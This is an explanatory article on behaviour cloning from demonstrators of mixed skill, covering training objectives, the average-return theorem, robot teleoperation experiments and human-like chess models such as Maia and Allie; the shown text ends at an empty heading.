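# Imitation learning from demonstrators of uneven skill

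## What does a machine learn by copying people of different skill?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of others performing it. These demonstrators can be people or other programs. Imitation learning suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Researchers have used imitation to train robots, autopilots, chess programs and language models.

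*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that much of the research assumes all the demonstrations come from a single expert who performs the task almost perfectly. Real datasets rarely fit that assumption. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe robot datasets that combine demonstrations from teleoperators (people who steer a robot remotely) of uneven experience. The makers of the dataset they used labelled two of its six operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Chess data are even more mixed. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from Lichess, a free chess site whose players ranged from total amateurs to the world champion at the time. What a program learns from such a mixture depends first of all on what its training rewards.

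### The training objective

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a chess position, for instance, a policy might put 40% on a knight move, 25% on a pawn move and spread the rest over the other legal moves. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' actions, with no reward signal, and the resulting policy is called a clone.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the procedure. The engineer cuts the demonstrations into pairs, each of which holds one situation and the action that the demonstrator took in it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside a neural network) to lower a loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts those actions. Where the actions form a list of separate options, as chess moves do, the standard loss is the cross-entropy:

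$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

Here M is the number of pairs, s_j is a situation, a_j is the action the demonstrator took, and π_θ(a_j | s_j) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ assigns that action. Each pair adds a penalty, which shrinks as the policy assigns more probability to the recorded action. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability is 50%, and 4.61 if it is 1%.

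The formula has no term for the quality of the action, so the policy lowers its loss by predicting a beginner's blunder as well as a master's best move. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticizes this in language models trained on human-written examples. The objective gives them an incentive to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones, and does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as an odd choice of synonym. The same problem arises in robotics. Human drivers of a robot may overshoot turns or hesitate, and Santana points out that even a perfect imitation of them can then perform badly. Guo and colleagues found that clones trained on slower operators also finished later.

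### Ten people and one choice

Suppose ten people face the same choice, once each. Six take option A, three take B and one takes C. A policy that gives the options 60%, 30% and 10% has an average loss of 0.90 on these ten records. Giving each option a third raises the loss to 1.10. Giving A 90% and the other two 5% each raises it to 1.26, because four of the ten people chose options that the policy treats as very unlikely. No other probabilities give a loss below 0.90, so training pushes the policy towards the proportions in the data.

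Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Transcendence* that if a learner has unlimited data and can fit any function, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy is exactly the average of the demonstrators' policies. They assume that every demonstrator contributes equally. In real data, a person who supplies more records counts for more. In robot learning this can favour slow demonstrators, because the standard sampling method that Guo and colleagues used draws on each demonstration in proportion to its length.

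There are two common ways to turn the clone's probabilities into an action. Sampling means choosing each action at random with the probability the clone assigns to it. Over a thousand choices, the clone would take A about 600 times, B about 300 and C about 100, so it reproduces the group's habits, including the rare ones. Top-choice play means always taking the action with the highest probability, which here is A. The chess models of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, which predict the moves of players in a chosen skill range, output the most likely move.

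Neither method takes into account whether A is a good choice. If A is the best option, top-choice play is right every time, even though four of the ten people were wrong. Gains of this kind have let some chess clones play better than every person in their data. If B is the best option, top-choice play never picks it, while sampling still does three times in ten.

A setting called temperature moves the clone between these two ways of acting. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the clone samples from its original probabilities. At 0.5, the share of A in the example rises from 60% to 78%, while B falls to 20% and C to 2%. At 0.1, the clone takes A 99.9% of the time, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into top-choice play. A temperature above 1 evens out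 the probabilities, so at 1.5 C gets 16% instead of 10%. Zhang and colleagues ran their chess clones at temperatures from 0.001, which is almost deterministic, to 1.5. They describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, which is fair except that the largest group wins even when it falls short of half.

### Steering round a tree

When people choose among separate options such as A, B and C, a clone that averages over them averages only their probabilities of choosing each option. A simple clone may average the actions themselves when they lie on a continuous scale, as steering angles, grip forces and joint positions do. Many such clones output a single number and train on the squared error, which is the square of the difference between that number and the demonstrator's action.

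If ten drivers are heading for a tree, and five steer 20 degrees to the left and five steer 20 degrees to the right, they all miss it. A clone that always steers left has no error on half of the records and an error of 40 degrees on the other half, so its average squared error is 800. A clone that drives straight ahead is 20 degrees off on every record, so its average squared error is 400. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours driving straight into the tree, which none of the drivers did. If six drivers go left and four go right, the best prediction is 4 degrees to the left, which is not much safer.

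Robots trained on conflicting demonstrations do average them in practice. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) collected 100 demonstrations of pushing a block past an obstacle, half going left and half going right. The clone trained on squared error pushed the block straight forward. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in robot navigation, where the average of a left and a right detour points into the obstacle. Differences in skill did not cause that failure, because the demonstrator was a planning program that saw the whole map. Good demonstrators can cause the same problem if their habits differ.

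Changing the error measure only partly helps. *Physical AI* explains that training on the absolute error favours the median action instead of the mean. If six drivers go left and four go right, the median is a proper left turn. With an even split, every angle between the two detours has the same absolute error, so going straight scores as well as turning. When an action consists of several numbers, such as joint positions, taking the median of each can combine parts of different demonstrations into a movement that does not work.

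The more thorough repair is to let the clone represent several alternatives and pick one. Some methods sort the demonstrated actions into bins and predict a bin first, while others start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action. *Physical AI* reports that, on an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre, a clone trained on squared error succeeded 6.7% of the time, while a clone that learned to score possible actions and then searched for a good one succeeded 83.3% of the time. Peng and colleagues had their robot choose a passage between obstacles before it chose a movement. It succeeded in 96.5% of the test cases with familiar numbers of obstacles, compared with at most 43% for four other methods that learned from the same kind of records.

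A clone of this type is in the same position as the ten people above. It can go left as often as the drivers did, or always take the more popular side. It may also switch routes halfway, because it chooses again with each prediction and, as Peng and colleagues note, successive choices can belong to different routes.

### Scoring attempts and scoring people

We can compare a clone's performance with its demonstrators' by using the return, which is the total reward or score of one whole attempt. In chess, it is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In a robot trial, it may be 1 if the robot finishes the task within a time limit and 0 otherwise. The return is weak evidence of how good any single action was, because a player can make several bad moves and still win if the opponent makes worse ones.

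A rating, by contrast, describes a person. It is a number that estimates a player's skill from the results of many games. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and a win against a much stronger opponent raises it more than a win against a weak one. In the best-known system, Elo, only the difference between two ratings matters. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in a magazine of the American Statistical Association, gives the rule that a lead of 400 points should make a player ten times as likely to win as to lose. Written as an expected score for player A against player B, with a draw counting as half a win, the rule is:

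$$E_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* gives the same figure, taken from the official table. A draw counts as half a win, so a player who wins 66 games out of 100, draws 20 and loses 14 also scores 76%.

Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the mean rating on the site in 2020 as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. By the Elo formula, which only approximates Glicko-2, a player rated 2000 would score about 94% against an average one. A clone trained on the whole site therefore learns from some players who would beat others almost every time. Ratings from different sites or federations are not directly comparable, because a rating depends on who else plays there.

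### Learning to fly

Behaviour cloning predates this abundance of data. In an early demonstration, described in *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues altered a flight simulator to log the pilot's actions. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) recounts the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to a landing, and produced about 90,000 recorded events. A learning program turned the records into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. Each of the seven stages of the flight had four trees, one for each control. During take-off, the tree learned from one pilot pulled the nose up hard once the aircraft was moving, until the nose had tilted up by more than 4 degrees.

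The researchers built a separate autopilot from each pilot's records because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle, which is the preferred technique, and another by repeatedly moving the elevators, the surfaces that tip the nose up or down. Pooling the records would have mixed two responses to the same situation, like the left and right detours round the tree.

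Even with a single teacher, the clone was not an exact copy. The researchers pruned branches near the tips of each tree until it could no longer fly the aircraft, then kept the smallest version that could. Bain and Sammut report that pruning appeared to remove the effects of inattention and of the corrections that followed it, and that the resulting rules flew very smoothly. They call this the "clean-up effect", which an earlier study by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had also found. Pruning removes a pilot's occasional slips but not a habit that the pilot shows on every flight. The clones were brittle, however, and could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the recorded flights, because they had rules for reacting but no representation of the goal.

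### Selection and conditioning

Training a separate autopilot for each pilot is workable with three pilots, but it is of little use for a chess site with a billion games or a robot dataset in which each operator recorded only a few dozen attempts. Researchers now usually pool the data and try to keep the weaker demonstrators from making the clone worse, usually in one of two ways.

Selection means discarding the demonstrators or attempts judged poor and cloning the rest. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) traces the interest in automatic scoring and filtering of robot demonstrations to the large differences that earlier studies found between operators. Conditioning means training the policy on all of the data, with an extra input in each record for how good the demonstrator or the attempt was. After training, the engineer sets this input to request the best behaviour. If the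 extra input is the return, the result is a return-conditioned policy.

Suppose that in the example of the ten people, B is the right answer and the three who chose it are the strongest. Selection keeps only their three records, so the clone chooses B, but it loses everything the other seven might have shown it, including how to act in situations the three never met. Conditioning on the return keeps all ten records and also yields B, provided that the three who chose B scored well and nobody else did. If one of the six who chose A got lucky and scored just as well, a policy conditioned on a high score chooses B 75% of the time and A 25%.

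## Is the copy as good as its average teacher?

Selection and conditioning both rest on the assumption that a plain clone of all the demonstrators is not good enough. Under ideal conditions, a clone that samples its actions gets exactly its demonstrators' average reward. Real clones rarely meet those conditions, and in the robot experiments below they perform much worse than their teachers.

### The average-return theorem

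Suppose several people attempt the same task many times, each supplying a fixed share of the attempts. The theorem has three conditions. First, the clone learns from unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities. Second, it observes everything that affects what happens next or how the attempt scores, including the number of the current time step. Third, it acts by sampling from the probabilities it has learned. Such a clone visits each situation, and takes each action there, exactly as often as the pooled demonstrators do, so its expected return is the average of theirs, weighted by their shares of the attempts.

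The proof uses two quantities. Let d_t(s) be the share of the pooled attempts that are in situation s at step t, and let d_t(s, a) be the share in which the demonstrator also takes action a there. With unlimited data, cloning gives each action the proportion that it has in the records:

$$\hat\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{d_t(s,a)}{d_t(s)}$$

The argument is by induction over time steps. The clone matches the pool at the start, and if it matches at any step, it also matches at the next.

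1. At step 1 nobody has acted yet, so the clone begins in each situation as often as the demonstrators do.
2. Suppose that at step t the clone is in situation s with probability d_t(s). It then takes action a with the probability given above. Multiplying the two gives d_t(s, a), so the clone's actions at step t match the pool as well.
3. The current situation and action, together with chance, determine the next situation. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, the share of attempts in s′ at the next step is the sum below. It is the same for the clone and the pool, because every term in it is the same.

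$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Repeating the last two steps carries the match to the end of the attempt. The return adds up the rewards r_t(s, a) collected on the way, so the clone's expected return is:

$$\sum_t \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\, r_t(s,a) = \sum_i w_i J_i$$

Here w_i is the share of attempts that demonstrator i supplied, and J_i is that demonstrator's expected return. A slow demonstrator produces more records per attempt, but the extra records belong to later time steps and do not raise w_i.

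In each situation, the clone weights demonstrators by how often they reached it. If an expert reaches a certain position in 90% of attempts and a novice in 10%, nine out of ten records there come from the expert, and the clone plays mostly like the expert. The equal average that Zhang and colleagues describe applies only in situations that all demonstrators reach equally often.

Researchers call these visit frequencies an occupancy measure. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) defines it in this step-by-step form for tasks of fixed length, and adds that the choice of action in a situation that is never visited does not affect the measure. The data therefore do not determine what a clone does in situations that no demonstrator reached, which is harmless as long as the clone never reaches them either.

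Syed, Bowling and Schapire gave the classic proof in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008). They proved that a single policy with no memory can earn the same expected return as a "mixed" policy, which picks one of several policies at random before an attempt and follows it to the end. A pool of demonstrators has the same structure, because one person plays each attempt from start to finish. The proof covers tasks without a fixed end, in which a discount makes later rewards count for less. It uses the fact that visits to a situation must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These equations are linear, so if each demonstrator's visit counts satisfy them, so does the weighted average of those counts, and dividing as above turns that average into a policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) restates the theorem and notes that its own results,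 which build on it, extend to attempts of limited length.

People also react to what happened earlier in an attempt. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) extended the result to such demonstrators. When future rewards are discounted, however, the match holds only if later records get less weight. Behaviour cloning weights all records equally, so it produces a biased copy of these people.

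The theorem guarantees the average but not the pattern of individual attempts. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. If the demonstrator always stops at the tenth action, a clone with no memory or step counter has a 10% chance of stopping each time. Its attempts last ten actions on average, but many end after two or three and some run past twenty.

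Ratings do not average the way returns do. If two chess players, rated 1000 and 2000, contribute equally to an ideal clone, its expected score against any opponent is the average of theirs. By the Elo formula, the two players would score 0.3% and 50% against an opponent rated 2000, so the clone would score 25%, like a player rated about 1811. Against an opponent rated 1000, it would score 75%, like a player rated about 1189. It would perform like a player rated 1500 only against opponents rated 1500.

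### Ten steps in a row

In a hypothetical ten-step task that succeeds only if every step is right, an expert gets each step right 99% of the time and a novice 80%, independently of the other steps. The expert completes the task in 90.4% of attempts (0.99 to the tenth power) and the novice in 10.7%. If each supplies half of the attempts, the average success rate is 50.6%.

Suppose a mistake stays invisible until a final check, so both people carry on after making one. At every step, half of the records come from the expert, and 89.5% of the recorded actions are right. A clone that observes only the current step also gets 89.5% of its steps right, so it completes the task in 33% of attempts (0.895¹⁰), which is 18 percentage points below the average of its teachers.

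The clone makes exactly as many slips as the pool. In the data, most slips fall in the novice's attempts, which leaves most of the expert's attempts clean. The clone scatters its slips over all of its attempts and so spoils more attempts. If each right step earned one point, the scattering would not matter. The expert would average 9.9 points, the novice 8 and the clone 8.95, as the theorem requires. The all-or-nothing score violates the full-view condition because it depends on earlier slips that the clone does not observe.

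Memory restores the average. Suppose that the clone's input includes whether each earlier step was right. After t right steps in a row, the attempt is more likely to be one of the expert's, and the share of records in which the next step is also right is:

$$\frac{0.99^{\,t+1} + 0.80^{\,t+1}}{0.99^{\,t} + 0.80^{\,t}}$$

The probability that a clone with memory takes the right step is 89.5% at the first step, 90.5% after one right step and 96.6% after nine. When we multiply the ten probabilities, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the chance of getting all ten steps right is (0.99¹⁰ + 0.80¹⁰)/2, or 50.6%. If the first step was a slip, the probability for the second falls to 80.9%, close to the novice's 80%. The clone therefore tends to continue an attempt as it began.

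A visible slip can have the same effect. If every slip ended the attempt at once, about 91 of the expert's 100 attempts and 13 of the novice's 100 would reach the tenth step. The records at that step would come mostly from the expert, and a clone with no memory would also reach 50.6%.

Forgetting can also help when a single success is enough. Suppose two people each have ten tries to open a lock. One succeeds on half of the tries and the other on 2%, so their chances of opening it within ten tries are 99.9% and 18.3%, an average of 59.1%. A clone with no memory succeeds on 26% of its tries, which gives it a 95.1% chance of opening the lock within ten.

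### Pauses and missing clocks

A clone can succeed less often than its demonstrator if its input leaves out the step number. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe a line of 1,000 positions with a goal at each end. The demonstrator starts at a random position, picks a direction at random and keeps to it, so it always reaches a goal within 1,000 steps. A clone that observes only its position has to choose a direction again at each step. Near the ends, most of the recorded moves go outwards, but around the middle they are split almost evenly between the two directions, so the clone wanders back and forth. It reaches a goal within 1,000 steps in only about 86% of attempts. If its input included the step number, it would be at each position at each step as often as the demonstrator is, and would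 therefore reach a goal within 1,000 steps every time. Lazzati and colleagues note that engineers do not normally include the step number.

A similar problem arises when people wait. In one of the recorded tasks, a person steers a robot hand to a drawer handle, pauses for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. The scene barely changes during the pause. A clone that acts only on the current view has no record of how long the hand has waited, so it assigns some probability to waiting and the rest to moving. It may pull too early or hold still for too long, and either can lead to situations missing from the data.

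To measure how far people's actions depend on the past, the researchers used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The view from about ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted a person's action better than the current view did, so people weren't reacting only to what was in front of them. Clones that acted on the current view succeeded in 68.9% of attempts. Clones that acted on a view from five steps earlier succeeded in 94%, much closer to the demonstrations, all of which succeeded.

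Capturing human pauses is only part of why the delay helps. Predicting several actions at once is a common technique with a similar effect. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much a clone gained from this technique and how much the demonstrators depended on the past. Some of the gain came from limiting the clone's own errors.

Giving a clone its whole history would satisfy the theorem, but Lazzati and colleagues report that such clones usually perform very poorly. They suspect the data become too sparse, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and few recur. A clone with a short memory is easier to train, and a short memory helped most of the robot clones in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021).

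### Small errors and unfamiliar situations

The other conditions are that the clone has unlimited data and samples its actions from the distribution it learned. A clone that always picks the most likely action can do better or worse than its average teacher. Limited data usually makes a clone worse.

With limited data, the clone's probabilities are slightly wrong. A small error moves the robot to a place that the demonstrators visited less often, where the clone has fewer records and makes larger errors. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the loss can double with each added step of the task, even when the clone predicts its teacher well in familiar situations. Acting on older views slows this growth, because the earlier situations have drifted less. With a ten-step delay, the growth factor in their bounds for a 20-step task falls from about a million to 121. Real tasks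 are much milder than this worst case.

More data also helps. On Libero-90, clones that carried out ten actions at a time led clones that chose each action from the current view by 39 points when both learned from 10 demonstrations per task, and by 20 points when both learned from 50.

### Six operators and two robot tasks

Guo and colleagues measured what happens when people of different skill teach the same clone. They used the robomimic dataset, for which Mandlekar and colleagues had six people steer simulated robot arms with their smartphones. Two operators were experienced (labeled "better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations per task.

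In the Can task, the robot moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it picks up a square nut and places it over a rod, which requires more precision. At 20 actions per second, Square demonstrations averaged 9 seconds for the better pair, 13 for the okay pair and 18 for the worse pair. Can demonstrations averaged 7, 9 and 15 seconds.

Guo and colleagues used only the better and worse pairs, with 100 demonstrations from each pair on each task. They trained clones on 12 to 100 demonstrations for Square and 10 to 100 for Can, varying the share from the worse pair. For the main Square training sets, they repeated each training run 24 times with different random choices. They ran each clone from 100 starting positions, for up to 200 seconds each, and recorded when it first succeeded so they could score the same attempts under different time limits.

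Their main measure is the data multiple, which is how many times as many demonstrations one group must supply as another for their clones to succeed equally often. They plotted the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, then fitted parallel lines, one for each training set. The horizontal distance between two lines gives the multiple.

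On Square, with robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, the multiple for the worse pair was 1.55, meaning that it took about 62 of their demonstrations to match 40 from the better pair. With a limit of 100 seconds, the multiple fell to 1.11. On Can, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the extra time removed much less of the gap.

The large fall on Square occurred because the clones inherited their teachers' slowness. In attempts that succeeded with a single grasp, clones of the worse pair took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as clones of the better pair. The same ratio in the demonstrations was 1.74. The worse pair of operators were slower even while moving, since removing near-motionless moments from both groups' recordings only reduced the ratio of their average lengths from 1.93 to 1.81. Clones of the worse pair also grasped the nut again more often, in 27% of attempts compared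 with 9%, and the operators themselves differed in the same way.

These slow successes count as failures if the time limit is short, but if it is long, the success rate doesn't reflect that a slow robot does less work in a day. Even with 100 seconds allowed, clones of the worse pair achieved 26% fewer successes per hour of running time when trained on 100 demonstrations.

### The cost of mixing

The theorem would lead us to expect a clone of a half-and-half pool to perform midway between clones of the two groups. On Square, it did not. These are the success rates of clones trained on 100 demonstrations:

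| Training set | Within 25 seconds | Within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All from the better pair | 55% | 57% |
| Half from each pair | 38% | 47% |
| All from the worse pair | 35% | 52% |

The mixed clones succeeded within 100 seconds less often than clones of the worse pair alone, by 5 points (95% interval 1 to 9). Replacing half of the inexperienced operators' demonstrations with the same number from experienced operators therefore made the clones worse. With 24 demonstrations, the two kinds of clone succeeded equally often, so mixing does not hurt at every dataset size.

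All of these clones also performed far worse than the people they copied. The recorded demonstrations ended in success, and only 13 of the worse pair's 100 ran past 25 seconds, so at least 93% of the pooled demonstrations met the shorter limit. The operators' true success rate may have been lower if they discarded failed attempts, but none of the theorem's conditions held. There were at most 100 demonstrations, the clones had no clock, and they acted with less randomness than their training implied. Their memory reset every ten steps, or half a second, which may be long enough to register how fast the arm is moving but not to keep a record of the whole attempt.

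To measure the effect of mixing, Guo and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations a half-and-half set would need if each one kept the value it had within its own group. With a 25-second limit on Square, a demonstration from the worse pair is worth 1/1.55, or 0.65, of one from the better pair. The average value in a half-and-half set is then 0.82, so about 49 mixed demonstrations should match 40 from the better pair. It actually took about 55. Averaged over the repeated trainings, the excess was 13% (95% interval 6% to 21%). It stayed at 13% to 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so late finishes cannot explain it. On Can, the excess was 9% (1% to 17%).

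One possible explanation was how training samples the data. The standard method favours long demonstrations, so the slower pair supplied 66% of the training material in a half-and-half set. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained 576 more clones on Square, half of them with a method that samples every demonstration equally often. The excess was 14% with equal sampling and 15% with the standard method. A change in the balance between the groups also could not explain the reversal, because any weighted average of their values lies between the two.

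A more likely explanation is that the operators' habits conflict. Fast and slow operators can respond to nearly the same view with different movements, and a clone that has no way to distinguish the operators may switch between those movements. Guo and colleagues say their results fit an earlier proposal of this kind, but they did not test the mechanism directly. Mixing demonstrations from the two experienced operators also lowered success. With 40 demonstrations, clones of just one of them had about 1.8 times the odds of success of clones trained on both. Differences in style may therefore matter more than differences in skill.

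Four operators are too few to separate skill from style. When Guo and colleagues paired one better operator with one worse operator, the sets needed between 15% fewer and 30% more demonstrations than predicted. Part of this spread arose because the two inexperienced operators were not equally useful. Training on one of them alone took 2.53 times as many demonstrations as training on the average experienced operator, and training on the other took 1.41 times as many. The second was more useful than one of the two operators labelled "okay", for whom the figure was 1.58, although these figures come from only three training runs each.

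The 13% therefore describes only these four people on Square, and its interval covers only the variation between training runs. Another group of operators could have a larger excess or none. Both tasks were simulated, and the clones received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images, so the experiment does not show how much mixing would hurt performance on a real robot. It also used at most 100 demonstrations per set, so it does not show whether the harm would shrink with thousands.

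Weaker demonstrations hurt a clone when they replace better ones, but adding them to an existing set helped. Adding 40 demonstrations from the worse pair to 40 from the better pair improved the clones as much as adding about 18 more from the better pair would have at the 25-second limit, and about 27 more at 100 seconds. Guo and colleagues found gains on Square at all four sizes they tested, from 12 added demonstrations to 40. According to the theorem, adding weaker demonstrators would hurt if data were unlimited, because it lowers the average. But with only 40 demonstrations, a clone still has much to learn about the task itself, and even a slow operator can teach some of it.

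## Do chess models built for a given rating make that rating's mistakes?

The robot clones inherited their teachers' slowness. Chess makes it easier to check whether clones also inherit mistakes, because ratings measure players' skill, game records contain every move, and chess engines (programs that play far better than any person) can evaluate each one.

An engine scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A lost pawn matters more in a level game than in one that is already won, so researchers convert the score into a probability of winning. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, use a formula from Lichess, in which c is the score from the player's point of view:

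$$W(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

In a level position, a move that loses 110 centipawns lowers the player's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. For a player who is ten pawns ahead, the same loss lowers it by about one percentage point. Jiao and colleagues, like McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg before them, call a move a blunder if it reduces the player's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points or more.

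A clone can be compared with the players it copies in several ways. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the clone's top choice is the move the person played. Strength is how well the clone scores against rated opponents. The error rate is how often the clone blunders in positions where people's blunder rate is known.

A clone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose 100 players with the same rating face the same position, and 70 find the good move while 30 make the same blunder. A perfect clone gives the two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%. If it always plays its top choice, it matches 70% of the players but never blunders. If it samples from those probabilities, it blunders 30% of the time, like the players, but matches only 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). If the 30 players had each blundered in a different way, sampling would match only 49%.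 Move-matching accuracy therefore favours a way of playing that removes mistakes.

### Nine networks for nine ratings

Before researchers trained clones for this purpose, chess sites made weaker computer opponents by limiting how many moves ahead an engine could search. An engine weakened this way may lose as often as a beginner, but it does not play like one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish, the leading engine. The versions matched human moves in only 33% to 41% of positions, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. Even for fairly weak players, one of the strongest versions predicted moves best.

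Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, was also tested at several stages of its training. The best version matched 46% of the human players' moves. Most versions predicted the moves of players of every rating about equally well, so an early version of Leela did not resemble a weak human either.

Maia consists of nine neural networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games in which both players belonged to its band. It receives the current position and the previous 12 half-moves, six by each player. Unlike an engine, it does not search through continuations. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, while including the previous moves raised it by about 3.

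To test the networks, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 10,000 games from each band. They excluded the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

Every Maia network matched at least 46% of players' moves in every rating band, and the best result was just under 53%. Each network's accuracy peaked near the rating it had learned from, usually slightly above it, and fell on both sides of the peak. The 1100 network was most accurate for players in the 1200 band, and the 1500 network for players in the 1700 band. One likely reason is that a network's top choice leaves out scattered mistakes, so it resembles a move by a somewhat better player.

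The networks were also more alike than their ratings suggest. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, although a player rated 800 points higher should score 99% of the points under the Elo formula. Much of the difference in strength must therefore come from a minority of moves.

### Predicting blunders directly

All of the Maia networks were less accurate when the human move was worse. They still predicted blunders better than Leela did at almost every level of severity, but Leela is a weak baseline for this. To find out how predictable blunders are, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder.

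A separate network, trained to predict blunders, learned from 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. On a test set with equal numbers of each, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone. Adding information such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and the engine's score raised this to 71.7%. Maia's move predictions were not a good way to predict blunders, and the specialised network did far better.

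In another test, they grouped all the players who had faced the same position and predicted whether more than 10% of them had blundered. The best network was right for 76.9% of positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that this task is easier because grouping reduces the noise in individual decisions. Some positions therefore reliably lead many players to blunder, although this does not show that they all choose the same wrong move. The test covers mostly openings and endgames, because few middlegame positions occur more than ten times.

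### One model with a rating as an input

Training each Maia network separately caused another problem. In the same position, the network for one rating might choose the right move, the next might blunder, and the one after that might choose the right move again, but people do not usually improve this way.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one. It divides ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of numbers for each. The network receives the position and the lists for the player's and opponent's bands. These lists change how it weighs features of the position, so it can predict different moves from the same position. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million games and sampled games between players of unequal skill more often than they occur, because such games are rare.

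Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the rating input in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Averaged across three broad skill groups, Maia-2 matched 53.3% of players' moves, while the best single Maia network matched 51.4%. Changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's chosen move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%. Maia-2 also gave more probability than the 1900 network to the moves people played, and the difference was especially clear for blunders. It may therefore capture human mistakes better than its top choices suggest.

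### Strength against human opponents

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested their clone, Allie, against people, because predicting recorded moves does not show how strong a clone is. Allie learned from 91 million Lichess games, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band. It processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text, and also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. To represent a rating, it blends two learned lists of numbers, one for players rated 500 and one for those rated 3000.

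The researchers ran several versions of Allie and a version of Maia that switched to the network closest to the opponent's rating. Over several weeks, the bots played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. A well-calibrated bot set to the opponent's rating should score about 50%. The researchers sorted the opponents into groups spanning 200 rating points, estimated each bot's rating from its results against each group and compared that estimate with the group's average rating. The table shows these gaps in rating points and the bots' estimated ratings against the weakest and strongest opponents.

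| Bot | Mean gap | Largest gap | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling only | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was close to the right strength for beginners but much too weak for experts, scoring only 11% against players above 2400. With adaptive search, it explored more continuations in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. This raised its rating against the strongest opponents by almost 400 points but its move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Two clones can therefore match human moves almost equally often and still differ greatly in strength.

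Rare errors can explain much of this. A clone with an extra 2% chance of blundering on each of 40 moves will make at least one extra blunder in 55% of its games, even though its move-matching accuracy falls by no more than two percentage points. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues observed that the versions without search lost pieces in ways strong players do not. Search removes some of these errors, but it also made Allie slightly too strong for beginners. Against 1100-rated players, plain sampling was the best calibrated of the four.

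In a survey after the games, one player praised Allie for making human mistakes instead of the absurd ones that weakened Stockfish makes. Others complained about blunders late in the game. All of them knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed.

### The limit on predicting weak players

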